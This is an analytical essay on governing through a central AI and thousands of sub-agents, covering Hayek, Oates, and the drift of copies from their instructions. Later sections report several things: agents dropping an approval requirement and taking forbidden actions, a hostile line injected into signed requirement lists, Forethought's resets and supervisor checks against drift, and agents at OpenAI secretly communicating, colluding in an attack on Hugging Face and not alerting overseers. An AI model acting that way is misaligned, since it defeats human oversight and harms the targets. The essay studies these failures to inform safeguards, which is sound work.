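Hanson's model of space colonisation forms part of the case for a singleton, but he also criticises world government. In his blog post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem to become less competent and accountable at larger scales. A world government built from them would face strong resistance and probably not last long. A competent one worries him more because it could decay, destroy civilisation through its own choices or forbid people to settle other planets, and it might govern well enough to stop any rival from appearing.

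Hanson's example of a competent government is futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy might aim to survive as long as possible and keep its residents happy. Hanson fears that such a government would suppress rivals while its culture slowly lost the habits that sustain a population, and that humanity would shrink comfortably towards extinction. The same worry applies to a capable central AI with those goals, even if it is not cruel and makes no obvious mistake.

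In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak governments in the past left room for competition, which weeded out harmful customs. Stronger government could let a society avoid this competition. Some places would use it for good purposes and do much better, while others would decline faster. He thinks this variation would be beneficial in the long run, despite a painful transition. However, the benefit depends on having many separately governed societies. A single world government would make one choice for all of them, and if the choice was bad, there would be no better-run society outside to replace it.

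Competition between governments also lets people escape bad ones. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders. He opposes a global state for the same reason he supports free migration. People can "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country, but they could hardly leave a world government.

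Bostrom offers the best reply to Hanson and Somin, suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. In the federal version of the AI government, countries could set different taxes and cities could run different schools. Residents could move between them, and each place could copy what worked elsewhere. This would preserve much of the competition that Hanson values, with less danger of it turning into war.

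But delegation would not preserve competition over the powers the central AI reserved. If the central AI banned a line of medical research because it feared new weapons, no country could allow the research and show that the ban was a mistake. Variety among countries would also last only as long as the central AI permitted it. Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would lack the outside checks that now limit a failing state. Neighbours can overtake or invade such a state, people can leave it, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. Each additional matter the central AI reserved would weaken these checks, even if reserving it solved a real coordination problem.

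## Dividing decisions between the centre and local sub-agents

Even a central AI that reserved only a few matters for itself would have to settle who decides the rest. Defenders of local government often appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to take it effectively. One of their main reasons is that local people know things that a distant government doesn't. A sub-agent in every town would weaken this reason, because the centre would have a local presence everywhere.

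### A decision about a water tariff

Suppose the federal version of the 10,101-agent government faces a dry spring. The central AI decides how two countries share a river, and each city sets the price of its own tap water. One city charges $2 per cubic metre and may have to charge more. To decide, it needs information from several levels of the government.

| Step | Information needed | Who has it |
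|---|---|---|
| Residents and firms choose how much water to use | What each use is worth to them, and how easily they could do without it | The residents and firms |
| The local sub-agent estimates demand and costs | Meter readings, leaks, repair costs, and which households can't pay more | The waterworks, its engineers and the welfare office |
| The national sub-agent compares cities | How much water each city could save, and at what cost | The local sub-agents, as estimates |
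| The central AI divides the river | The flow upstream, the weather forecast and the needs of both countries | River gauges, weather services and the two national sub-agents |
| The central AI sends an instruction back down | How each city will respond to it | Nobody yet |

Information loses detail as it passes from residents to the centre. A laundry owner may know that she would reuse her rinse water if the price of water rose by 50 cents, but the local sub-agent may have only her meter reading, and the national one only an estimate for the whole city.

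The centre also has to choose what kind of instruction to send. If it orders the city to charge $2.60, it needs to know how much water people there will save at that price. If it limits how much each city may draw from the river, it needs to know what water is worth in one city compared with another. But if it charges every city the same fee for river water and lets each set its own tariff, it mainly needs to know how much water the river can spare, because it can adjust the fee until the cities' total use is within that amount.

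### Hayek's knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of a whole economy and explained how a price can achieve so much with so little information. He wrote that every economy involves planning, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately. Later readers understand his argument as combining three claims about knowledge, and AI affects each differently.

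The first claim is that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. Experts may be able to collect scientific knowledge in one place, but not knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. These facts also keep changing, so a central board that gathered them all before issuing orders would respond too slowly.

Second, some knowledge gets lost in reporting. Hayek noted that statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, even when the difference matters. He concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on these differences to the "man on the spot". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* adds a deeper obstacle, tacit knowledge, which is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. An engineer can report that a valve leaks,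 but she may be unable to explain how she hears that a pump is about to fail.

The third claim is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people choose and trade. Hayek only hints at this near the end of his essay, where he mentions that people constantly acquire knowledge as well as communicate it. Acemoglu (2023) reads him as claiming that markets discover or even produce new information. For example, a household may not know how much it values a green lawn until it gets the bill for watering one.

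Prices solve much of the problem of scattered facts. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

The river fee works the same way. Suppose two cities each draw 60,000 cubic metres a day, but the river can spare only 90,000 in total. For every 10 cents charged per cubic metre, City A cuts its daily use by 4,000 cubic metres and City B by 1,000, because A's factories can easily recycle water. A fee of 60 cents brings the total down to 90,000. City A saves 24,000 and City B 6,000, and together they give up uses of water worth $9,000 a day. If the centre instead ordered each city to save 15,000, they would give up uses worth about $14,000 a day.

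The central AI could find the right fee by trial and error, without information about the factories. The economist Oskar Lange made a similar proposal in defence of socialism, according to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026). His planning board would set prices and revise them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

However, a fee measures what people are willing to pay, so it can give a rich family's lawn more weight than a poor family's laundry. Somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

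### What a sub-agent in every town would change

A sub-agent in every town would make the problem of scattered facts much smaller. It could read the meters every minute, ask any resident a question and pass on details instead of averages. But residents would still have to answer honestly. A factory owner who wants cheap water can claim that recycling is impossible, and the sub-agent may be unable to check. Hayek noted that other people can use someone's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or get their active cooperation.

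In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical model of a firm. A headquarters works with two managers, who might each run a café. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and they then divide the income by the Shapley value, a formula based on what each party adds to each group that could form. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can still run it if negotiations with headquarters fail.

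For example, suppose the manager's extra effort to learn the neighbourhood's tastes adds $12 to income if she works with headquarters, with or without the other manager, and $8 if she runs the café alone. Under the formula, she gets a third of what her effort adds with all three parties, a sixth of what it adds with headquarters only, and half of what it adds when she is on her own. If headquarters owns the café, she gets $4 + $2 = $6. If she owns it, she gets another $4, or $10 in total, so she has more reason to make the effort. As long as nobody else can acquire her local knowledge, headquarters has the same incentives either way, and the firm produces more if she owns the café.

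AI can reverse this result by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value she could achieve alone. If α is 0.5, λ has to be greater than 2.5.

AI also lets headquarters process more information. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

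λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, the threshold is about 7.6 if headquarters can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.5 if it can handle all 100. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, since the formulas give sufficient but not necessary conditions.

In the model, the case for central control of water is stronger for cities that share a river than for cities with their own wells. Decentralisation in this model depends on who controls the waterworks, so placing a sub-agent in a city would not count. The centre would gain the local knowledge and keep control, but people would then have less reason to produce new local knowledge. For example, an engineer who can't change anything about the waterworks has little reason to study the pipes.

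Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from business. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to call in extra staff. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would sell. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases suggest that central control with good data can be profitable, at least for standard products. But a city's residents usually have only one water supplier, so they can't switch the way unhappy cookie customers can.

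In response, the economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could also move knowledge in the other direction, by giving café owners access to headquarters' own tacit knowledge about, for instance, marketing and supply chains. The owners might then not need headquarters. Likewise, a small city with its own AI might forecast demand and plan repairs as well as a national ministry does. This would weaken the common argument that small polities lack the expertise to govern themselves.

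Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they still expect centralisation to prevail where local decisions strongly affect one another. Goldfarb's argument requires wide access to powerful AI, which he thinks competition between several models would encourage. A central AI that kept the best models for itself would remove that access. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and the same caution applies to conclusions about a world government.

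### Knowledge that people can't report

Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, argues that more data would not solve the problem of tacit knowledge. Its example is a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A record of the meeting might include the conversation and the accounts but not the handshake. Whoever decided what to record has already judged what matters, and the AI inherits that judgement.

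This is a good reason to distrust a planner that works only from files, but a weaker reason to distrust a sub-agent that deals with residents for years. The sub-agent would gain its own experience, and it wouldn't need to explain its judgements any more than the bank manager does. A machine may be able to learn a skill even when the knowledge behind it is hard to report. Cosmos Institute accepts that self-driving cars have done this for driving, but replies that human intentions are much more ambiguous than traffic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect humans to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, although they think it will shrink.

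Knowledge that doesn't exist yet is harder for a planner to obtain. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, a portable cassette player. Sony's research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita successfully launched one anyway in 1979. A survey couldn't have predicted this, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI planners. It claims that people don't fully know their own preferences until they have to choose under a binding constraint, such as a limited budget. A planner is trained on records of such choices, so if it replaced them with its own decisions, it would stop receiving new records. The paper presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a technology that reveals preferences without binding constraints would refute it.

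Computing power may be a less fundamental limit. Under an optimistic assumption about the method, *Crisis without Collapse* estimates that a computer performing a billion billion operations a second could solve one simplified planning problem of size ten billion in about six days. The realistic problem is far harder, but the paper adds that markets don't solve it either.

A central AI could still gain new knowledge by experimenting. For instance, the local sub-agent could offer recycled water at a lower price and see who buys it. The result would be informative only if residents paid real bills and could refuse the offer, so the AI would have to leave many choices to households and firms, but not necessarily to a city council. Hayek's argument therefore supports economic freedom more directly than it supports self-government by polities.

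There is little direct evidence on how well different kinds of planners discover new things. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* uses a computer experiment to compare one central planner with several partly independent ones, but says the experiment doesn't yet give them the same discovery problem. A reader of Cosmos Institute's article objects that it holds central planning to too high a standard, since AI might make such planning many times better than it is now even if perfect planning is impossible.

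### Oates's decentralisation theorem

Another argument for local authority is that people in different places want different things. The economist Wallace Oates set this out in 1972 as the decentralisation theorem. If a local service doesn't affect neighbouring polities and costs no less to provide centrally, giving each polity the level that suits it is at least as good as giving them all the same level, and usually better.

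For example, suppose one city wants sewage treatment at level 4 and another wants level 8. Each city's loss is the squared distance between the level it wants and the level it gets. If both get level x, the total loss is

(x − 4)² + (x − 8)²

The best uniform level is 6, which gives each city a loss of 4, for a total loss of 8. If each city gets the level it wants, the total loss is 0.

This calculation favours local government only if the central government provides the same level in every city. Human governments often do this, because they lack local information or because the law requires equal treatment. But a central AI could tell one sub-agent to provide level 4 and the other to provide level 8. The loss would again be 0, so the theorem would no longer give a reason to prefer local authority. Any such reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as the centre's mistakes about what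 people want, or the value of self-government apart from its results.

### Spillovers and mistakes

A central AI has an advantage when one city's decision affects another, but it loses some of that advantage if it misjudges what people want. Suppose the two cities share a lake, and each unit of treatment in one city gives the other a benefit of s. Cities that consider only themselves still choose 4 and 8. The best levels for both cities together are 4 + s/2 and 8 + s/2, where a small further increase would harm a city as much as it helped its neighbour.

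Suppose also that a central AI that tailors its policy misjudges what each city wants by an amount e, either too high or too low. Compared with the best joint levels, the total losses are:

- s²/2 if the cities decide for themselves, because each provides s/2 too little
- 8 if the centre sets the best uniform level, which is 6 + s/2
- 2e² if the centre tailors the levels.

| Benefit to the neighbour (s) | Centre's error (e) | Loss if cities decide | Loss with a uniform level | Loss if the centre tailors |
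|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 18 | 8 | 12.5 |

Local decisions are better than tailored ones when the centre's error exceeds s/2. A uniform level is better than local decisions when s exceeds 4, the difference between what the two cities want. It is also better than tailoring when the centre's error exceeds 2, provided the centre knows the average of what the cities want.

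The calculation assumes that local governments know what their residents want, which isn't always true. If they typically misjudge it by m, their average loss rises by 2m². A city council that listens only to a few landowners could easily know less than a sub-agent that talks to everyone.

The centre could do better than all three options by paying each city s for every unit of treatment and letting it choose the level. The cities would then choose 4 + s/2 and 8 + s/2. The centre could raise the money with a charge that doesn't depend on their choices. Like the river fee, this method puts a price on the effect on neighbours and leaves the rest of the decision to the city. The centre needs to know s, which depends on how much people value a clean lake, but it doesn't need to know how much treatment either city wants for itself.

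### How people adapt to a planner

The examples so far assume that people's wishes are fixed and their responses follow a stable pattern. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that a powerful AI would disturb such patterns by acting on them. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers design it as though the world didn't respond to it.

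The argument concerns the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken. When people respond to an AI, this function depends on the AI's policy, which is its whole rule for choosing actions, but standard training methods treat the function as fixed.

A council that changed its water tariff once a year might find from its records that a 10% rise cuts use by 3%. If a sub-agent starts changing the tariff every week, residents may install tanks and fill them when water is cheap. The same 10% rise could then have a different effect, even in the same weather, because residents are responding to the policy of weekly changes as well as to the new price.

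Trivedi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation: people change their habits and skills, institutions change their rules, and other AI systems change their behaviour. For example, they cite research on electricity grids in which automated devices all responded to the same price signal. Demand sometimes moved to another time instead of falling, and the devices created new peaks. A water tariff that changed every hour could have the same effect on a city full of automatic pumps.

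An AI can adopt a new policy within days, while people take months or years to learn new skills or pass new laws. A few-week trial of a new tariff might therefore look successful because it ends before the harm appears.

People's preferences can change too. If the city that wanted treatment level 8 got level 6 for a generation, its residents might come to want 6. The measured loss would then fall to 0, even though the centre never gave the city what it originally wanted. If a planner partly shapes people's preferences, satisfying those preferences is weaker evidence that it serves people well.

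Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation "self-undermining" when an AI exploits past patterns so aggressively that people's responses make its results worse. They model the total effect of a policy change as its direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, plus the effect of the responses. If a sharper tariff directly saves 10 units of water and the responses waste 4, the city still saves 6, but if they waste 13, it uses 3 more units than before.

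This result holds only if the responses are harmful and large enough. Some responses help, as when a higher price leads residents to repair leaks. The argument therefore shows only that a planner can fail in this way.

### Whether a planner could predict the responses

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a capable planner may not succeed in including people's responses in its model. Past data can't show what happens when a new kind of AI operates at an unprecedented scale. People may respond to the prediction itself. And millions of people, institutions and machines could respond to one another in too many ways to calculate.

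People can sometimes be predicted even when they react to the prediction. Suppose the sub-agent publishes a forecast F of the next day's water use, and residents save more when the forecast is high, so that actual use is 150 − F/2. A forecast of 150 leads to use of only 75. But a forecast of 100 comes true, and a sub-agent that knows the formula can calculate that number. It could also find it by publishing each day's actual use as the forecast for the next day. If the first forecast were 150, the next three would be 75, 112.5 and 93.75, and later ones would keep getting closer to 100.

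The problem is harder when people change the formula on purpose. If farmers learn that a high forecast raises the tariff, they may hide some of their use. The sub-agent then has to predict how they will try to mislead it, and they may try to predict its countermeasures. Trivedi and colleagues argue that any real planner has to stop somewhere in this chain and treat everyone's behaviour beyond that point as fixed.

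The paper compares the problem to financial markets, where decades of better models haven't produced reliable long-term predictions, because traders exploit any pattern until it disappears. The comparison is weaker for a central AI and the residents of a town. Traders have strong incentives and tools similar to their rivals', but residents might face a planner far more capable than they are. The paper also cites experiments in which language models played repeated games badly, for example by never cooperating again with a player who had failed to cooperate. More advanced models may do better than the ones tested.

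The argument shows that a good record on past data isn't enough to justify confidence in a planner. The planner would have to watch how people responded and revise its policy, and it would learn about some responses only after they had happened. But human governments face the same problem, since residents can also install tanks in response to a council's tariff. The argument doesn't show that a central AI would handle such responses worse than separate governments do. Trivedi and colleagues also raise an objection about legitimacy, which would apply even if the AI predicted everything correctly.

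A central AI could also make people easier to predict by limiting what they can do. If it banned private wells and storage tanks, its forecasts of water use would improve because residents had fewer choices, not because it better understood what they wanted.

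## Keeping sub-agents faithful to their instructions

A central AI would depend on 10,100 sub-agents to do what it intended, however well it divided decisions among them. Kings and ministers have the same difficulty with their officials, and economists call it the principal-agent problem. Copies of a single AI model would avoid some of its usual causes, but they could still misread an instruction, change as they gained experience, or receive contradictory orders from two authorities.

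### The principal-agent problem among copies

An agent is hard to keep faithful when it has aims of its own and the principal can't fully see what it knows or does. Suppose a king sends a governor to collect taxes in a distant province. The governor can keep 100 coins and report a bad harvest. If the king's inspectors catch one theft in four, the penalty has to exceed 400 coins for stealing to lose money on average. The king might also pay his governors well, move them every few years or appoint only relatives.

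A copy of an AI model has no family to enrich and no career to advance, unless its training or its job gives it something similar. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that developers who understood how to give an AI particular goals could make it pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than most people, who also care about things like survival and status. Such a sub-agent would lack most of a human governor's reasons to steal. But a king's usual remedies, such as fines and pensions, would not work on an agent that has no use for money, so the central AI would have to rely on training, testing and replacement.

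Copies of the same AI can come into conflict because of the jobs they are given. For example, two copies might govern cities on the same river, each with an instruction to keep its own residents supplied with water. Their parameters are identical, but in a drought each has a reason to exaggerate its city's needs. Forethought describes a similar problem with digital copies of a human brain, which could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. The central AI could tell both sub-agents to serve the whole river basin instead, but then neither city would have an advocate.

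Experience can also make copies diverge. A sub-agent that has spent ten years in a fishing port has different memories from one in a mining town, and the residents of each town will have learned which arguments persuade their sub-agent. Human values appear to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and Forethought warns that if AI values are similar, learning could occasionally shift them. If an AI instead stored its goals separately from everything else it knew, new facts would not change them.

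The meaning of a goal can also shift, even if nobody changes the instructions. A sub-agent told to keep public order might, after years of violent strikes, start to count a peaceful picket line as disorder.

### An instruction that passes through two handovers

In the 10,101-agent government, an instruction from the central AI passes to a national sub-agent and then to a local one. Suppose each handover preserves it with probability 0.99. Both succeed with probability 0.99², or 0.9801, so on average 199 of the 10,000 local sub-agents act on a corrupted instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula. If each handover loses a share ε of what the principal intended, the share lost after k handovers is

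1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 0.03, about 14% is lost after five handovers and 26% after ten.

On average, 100 of the 199 errors come from one national sub-agent that gets the instruction wrong and misleads all 100 of its cities. The other 99 national sub-agents pass the instruction on correctly to 9,900 cities, and 99 of those cities get it wrong on their own. The total therefore depends heavily on how many national sub-agents make a mistake.

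| National sub-agents in error | Probability | Average number of cities misled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 199 |
| 2 | 18% | 298 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 397 or more |

Scattered errors are easier to find than shared ones. A city that suddenly rations water while its neighbours don't will attract attention, but if every city in a country follows the same wrong rule, comparing them won't reveal the error.

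The central AI could send its original text straight to every city. Mistakes by national sub-agents in passing on the text would then no longer reach the cities, and the average number of misled cities would fall to 100. If each local sub-agent also repeated the instruction back and the centre caught nine errors in ten, the number would fall to 10. This works for a rule that is the same everywhere, such as a ban on a chemical. But if a country is ordered to cut its water use by 20%, the national sub-agent has to work out how much each city should save, and sending the original text doesn't protect the cities from a mistake in that step.

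### How instructions weaken between current agents

The probability of 0.99 is an assumption, and current agents can do much worse. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could build other AI agents. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, sometimes failed to pass on the name of a data field that the finished program needed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the name in 4 of 18 builds. If the government's handovers failed that often, almost 4,000 of the 10,000 cities would receive a corrupted instruction. However, nobody had told the orchestrator to copy the name word for word, and adding that instruction would be an easy improvement.

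A requirement can also be passed on in a way that no longer makes it sound binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which an agent had to stop until it got approval. One AI correctly noticed that the approval was missing, another wrote a note for the next stage, and a third saw only the note. In one example, the note called the missing security approval a formality, so the third AI acknowledged the gap but asked to send the document anyway.

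Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. When the note carried the original requirement, the requirement was never weakened and no agent chose a forbidden action. Notes that had gone through several simulated rounds of shortening weakened the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that deferred responsibility for the problem weakened the requirement less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. Restoring the full requirement to a set of damaged notes reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

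The tasks were artificial, and because the experimenters changed the wording and format of the notes along with the number of rounds, the 97.2% doesn't measure the effect of extra handovers alone. The result still suggests that a central AI should check whether a rule is still binding in its sub-agents' orders, as well as whether it appears there. For example, "Cut off no household without a judge's approval" could reach a city as advice to consult a judge where practical.

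Engineers can protect an instruction in transit by signing it, which means attaching a code that stops matching if anyone alters the text. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator list each of a user's requirements with an exact quotation. Ordinary software then signed the list and checked the final decision against it. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of final decisions that broke a requirement during attacks from 69.4% to 9.0%.

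The signature did not protect against a list that was wrong from the start. When the experimenters added one hostile line to the request before signing, the share of bad decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% in one model and from 16.7% to 97.2% in another. Likewise, if a national sub-agent misunderstood the central AI and then signed its own orders, the signature would prove to 100 cities that the wrong orders were authentic.

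Information also has to travel back up. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator asked another agent to find economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending similar requests that met the same obstacle. Similarly, a national sub-agent could keep ordering a city to repair a pump if nobody told it that the parts are no longer made.

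### Four protections against drift

Forethought describes four protections an institution could use if its AI systems sometimes changed their goals. All four were designed to keep goals stable, and each has a drawback when the system's job is to govern a particular city well.

Resetting returns an AI to an earlier state that testers have examined thoroughly. A sub-agent that issues parking permits could be reset every morning without losing anything important, but one that runs the waterworks would forget which engineers give honest estimates and which pump makes a strange noise before it fails. Written notes would save some of this knowledge, though they could also pass on the old sub-agent's mistakes. Forethought therefore recommends frequent resets only for tasks that don't need much long-term context. It also notes that resetting a human mind this way would raise severe ethical problems,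 and that AI systems might matter morally too.

The reliability of a reset depends on the tests behind it. An AI might behave badly only in situations that testers can't easily produce, including ones that take years to unfold, and simulating a decade of a city's life would be expensive. Forethought suggests supervising the AI more closely in such situations and using tools that let supervisors inspect its internal computations, though Forethought is unsure how readable those computations will be.

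For unusual or high-stakes decisions, the institution can consult a fresh copy, which knows only what it needs to judge the case. Suppose a sub-agent wants to evacuate a district because it distrusts a dam. The fresh copy has had no time to drift, but it has also never dealt with the dam or the people who maintain it. Its verdict depends on its briefing, which the sub-agent that may have drifted would probably write. Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss what to tell further copies. This takes time, which the district may not have if the dam is failing. If the copies still disagree, somebody has to judge whether the better-informed ones have been corrupted or have simply learned something. And a sub-agent that doesn't recognise a case as unusual won't consult anyone.

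A sub-agent that needs years of memory can keep that memory if other AI systems with less context supervise its decisions. These supervisors may not know whether each decision is the best one, but Forethought expects that they could stop catastrophic ones. However, they may also stop many sound decisions. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, and a supervisor stops 90% of the dangerous decisions and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, it stops 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 200 sound ones. Those sound decisions will often be ones that make sense only to someone who knows the city. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a stricter check on lists of requirements. The check stopped all the bad decisions that the hostile line had caused, but it also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

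Supervision also misses slow or minor harm, such as when a sub-agent gradually favours one neighbourhood. The supervisor is itself an agent and may need supervision too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in the chain check the facts against an independent source. A supervisor overseeing water, for example, could read the river gauges directly instead of relying on the city's reports.

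The last protection is a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds. If each copy makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. Votes therefore work well against random drift, but they can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. Copies need different experiences to make independent mistakes, and this conflicts with giving them all the same knowledge of a city. If all five spend ten years there, the same lobbyists can try to influence all of them. If four of them are newcomers, they can outvote the only one that knows the city.

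Forethought concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to avoid. This applies to an institution willing to sacrifice a great deal for stability, if necessary by refusing to consider ideas that might change its AI systems' values. A city government must respond to new circumstances, so it could not adopt every such measure.

### What experiments on teams of agents have found

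Experiments with language models give some evidence on how groups of agents fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of such groups at work in seven software frameworks. From 150 of these records, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Annotators who applied this classification separately agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, though the kinds of failure are more likely to have lasted.

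*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found two of these groups of failures when agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents that criticised one another's work gave up a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A government that used majority votes should therefore collect the copies' votes before letting them talk to one another.

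*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures to find when a team does better than a single agent. Each had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue and costs separately, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The average effect of using a team was close to zero. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

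This evidence suggests that a central AI could safely give each city's school rosters to a different sub-agent, but that one agent might plan a drought response better than a group of agents. However, the teams had at most four agents, so the result may not hold for thousands.

Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Compared with a single agent, teams with a central coordinator multiplied errors by 4.4, while teams whose members never communicated multiplied them by 17.2. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, however, error multiplication no longer significantly predicted how well a team performed. The coordinator's checks may still be useful, but these figures don't show that more central control makes a government better.

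Tests of individual agents can also miss problems that appear only when many agents interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group can fail in ways that none of its members would alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a striking example in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI studying an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's report on the investigation, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate without permission.

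The agents formed a hierarchy, and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Many recognised that they were going beyond their task, and some asked one another what was allowed. The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

These agents were taking a very difficult security test rather than running a city, and the investigation covered only part of what happened. Even so, their behavior is bad news for any plan that relies on copies to supervise each other. Supervision fails if the supervisors side with the agents they supervise, and five votes mean little if the voters have secretly agreed on the answer. Separating the copies would help, but in this case the separation failed. The investigators also had so much material that they needed AI agents to read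 it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

### When local law and the centre disagree

All these protections depend on somebody knowing what faithful behaviour would be. But in the minimal and federal versions of the government, a sub-agent can't be faithful to both the central AI and its own polity when their instructions conflict.

Suppose a city of 800,000 people has a law that guarantees each resident 100 litres of water a day, or 80,000 cubic metres for the whole city. During a drought, the central AI limits the city to 70,000 cubic metres from the river, its only source. The sub-agent has to break either the limit or the law. Three rules could tell it what to do:

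- The central AI always prevails.
- Local law prevails except on reserved powers.
- An independent court decides.

The rules lead to different results in different disputes.

| Order from the central AI that conflicts with city law | The centre prevails | Local law prevails outside reserved powers | A court decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take less water from the shared river | Obey | Obey, since the centre reserves shared rivers | Follow the ruling |
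| Change the school timetable | Obey | Refuse | Follow the ruling |
| Put cameras in classrooms for security | Obey | Depends on whether this counts as security | Follow the ruling |

If the centre always prevails, supervisors can treat any refusal as a fault, which makes their job easy. Forethought makes a related argument about institutions with complex goals, which could train every AI system to understand the goal for itself or have a central source interpret it and check that the others intend to follow that interpretation. Forethought tentatively prefers the central source because it can study hard cases carefully, the other systems can consult it when unsure, and different parts of the institution are less likely to fight over conflicting interpretations. The whole institution would then depend on one interpreter, though Forethought suggests using several and settling their disagreements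 first.

For the polities, this rule would make the federal version little different from the unitary one, since the centre could withdraw any local power in the middle of a dispute. The rule would also let corrupted orders through. If a national sub-agent garbled an instruction and told 100 cities to close their schools, all 100 would close them.

Giving priority to local law outside the reserved powers would stop some of these errors. Sub-agents in the 100 cities would compare the order with their own school laws and refuse, and so many refusals at once would alert the centre. But supervisors would need to know 10,000 bodies of local law to tell a lawful refusal from a disloyal one. A drifted sub-agent could use a local law as an excuse to disobey, or persuade the council to pass one for that purpose.

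The harder problem with this rule is deciding what counts as security, as with the classroom cameras. If the central AI decides, the result is much the same as if it always prevailed. If each sub-agent decides, 10,000 copies may reach thousands of different answers.

Human federations often use courts to draw this line. In the United States, for example, federal law overrides state law only within the powers the constitution gives the federal government, and courts decide where those powers end. A court could also settle the water case in more detail than the other two rules allow. It might uphold the limit but forbid the centre from telling the city how to divide the 70,000 cubic metres.

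While the sub-agent waits for the court to rule, it could take the course that is easier to undo, which means leaving the cameras uninstalled. With water, neither course may be easy to undo, since residents could go without water during the wait if the sub-agent withholds it, and the country downstream can't recover what the city has already used. The court would need judges who could rule within hours. AI judges could, but if they were copies of the central AI's model, the city would have little reason to consider them independent. Human judges would be more independent but might struggle to follow a technical argument between two AI agents.

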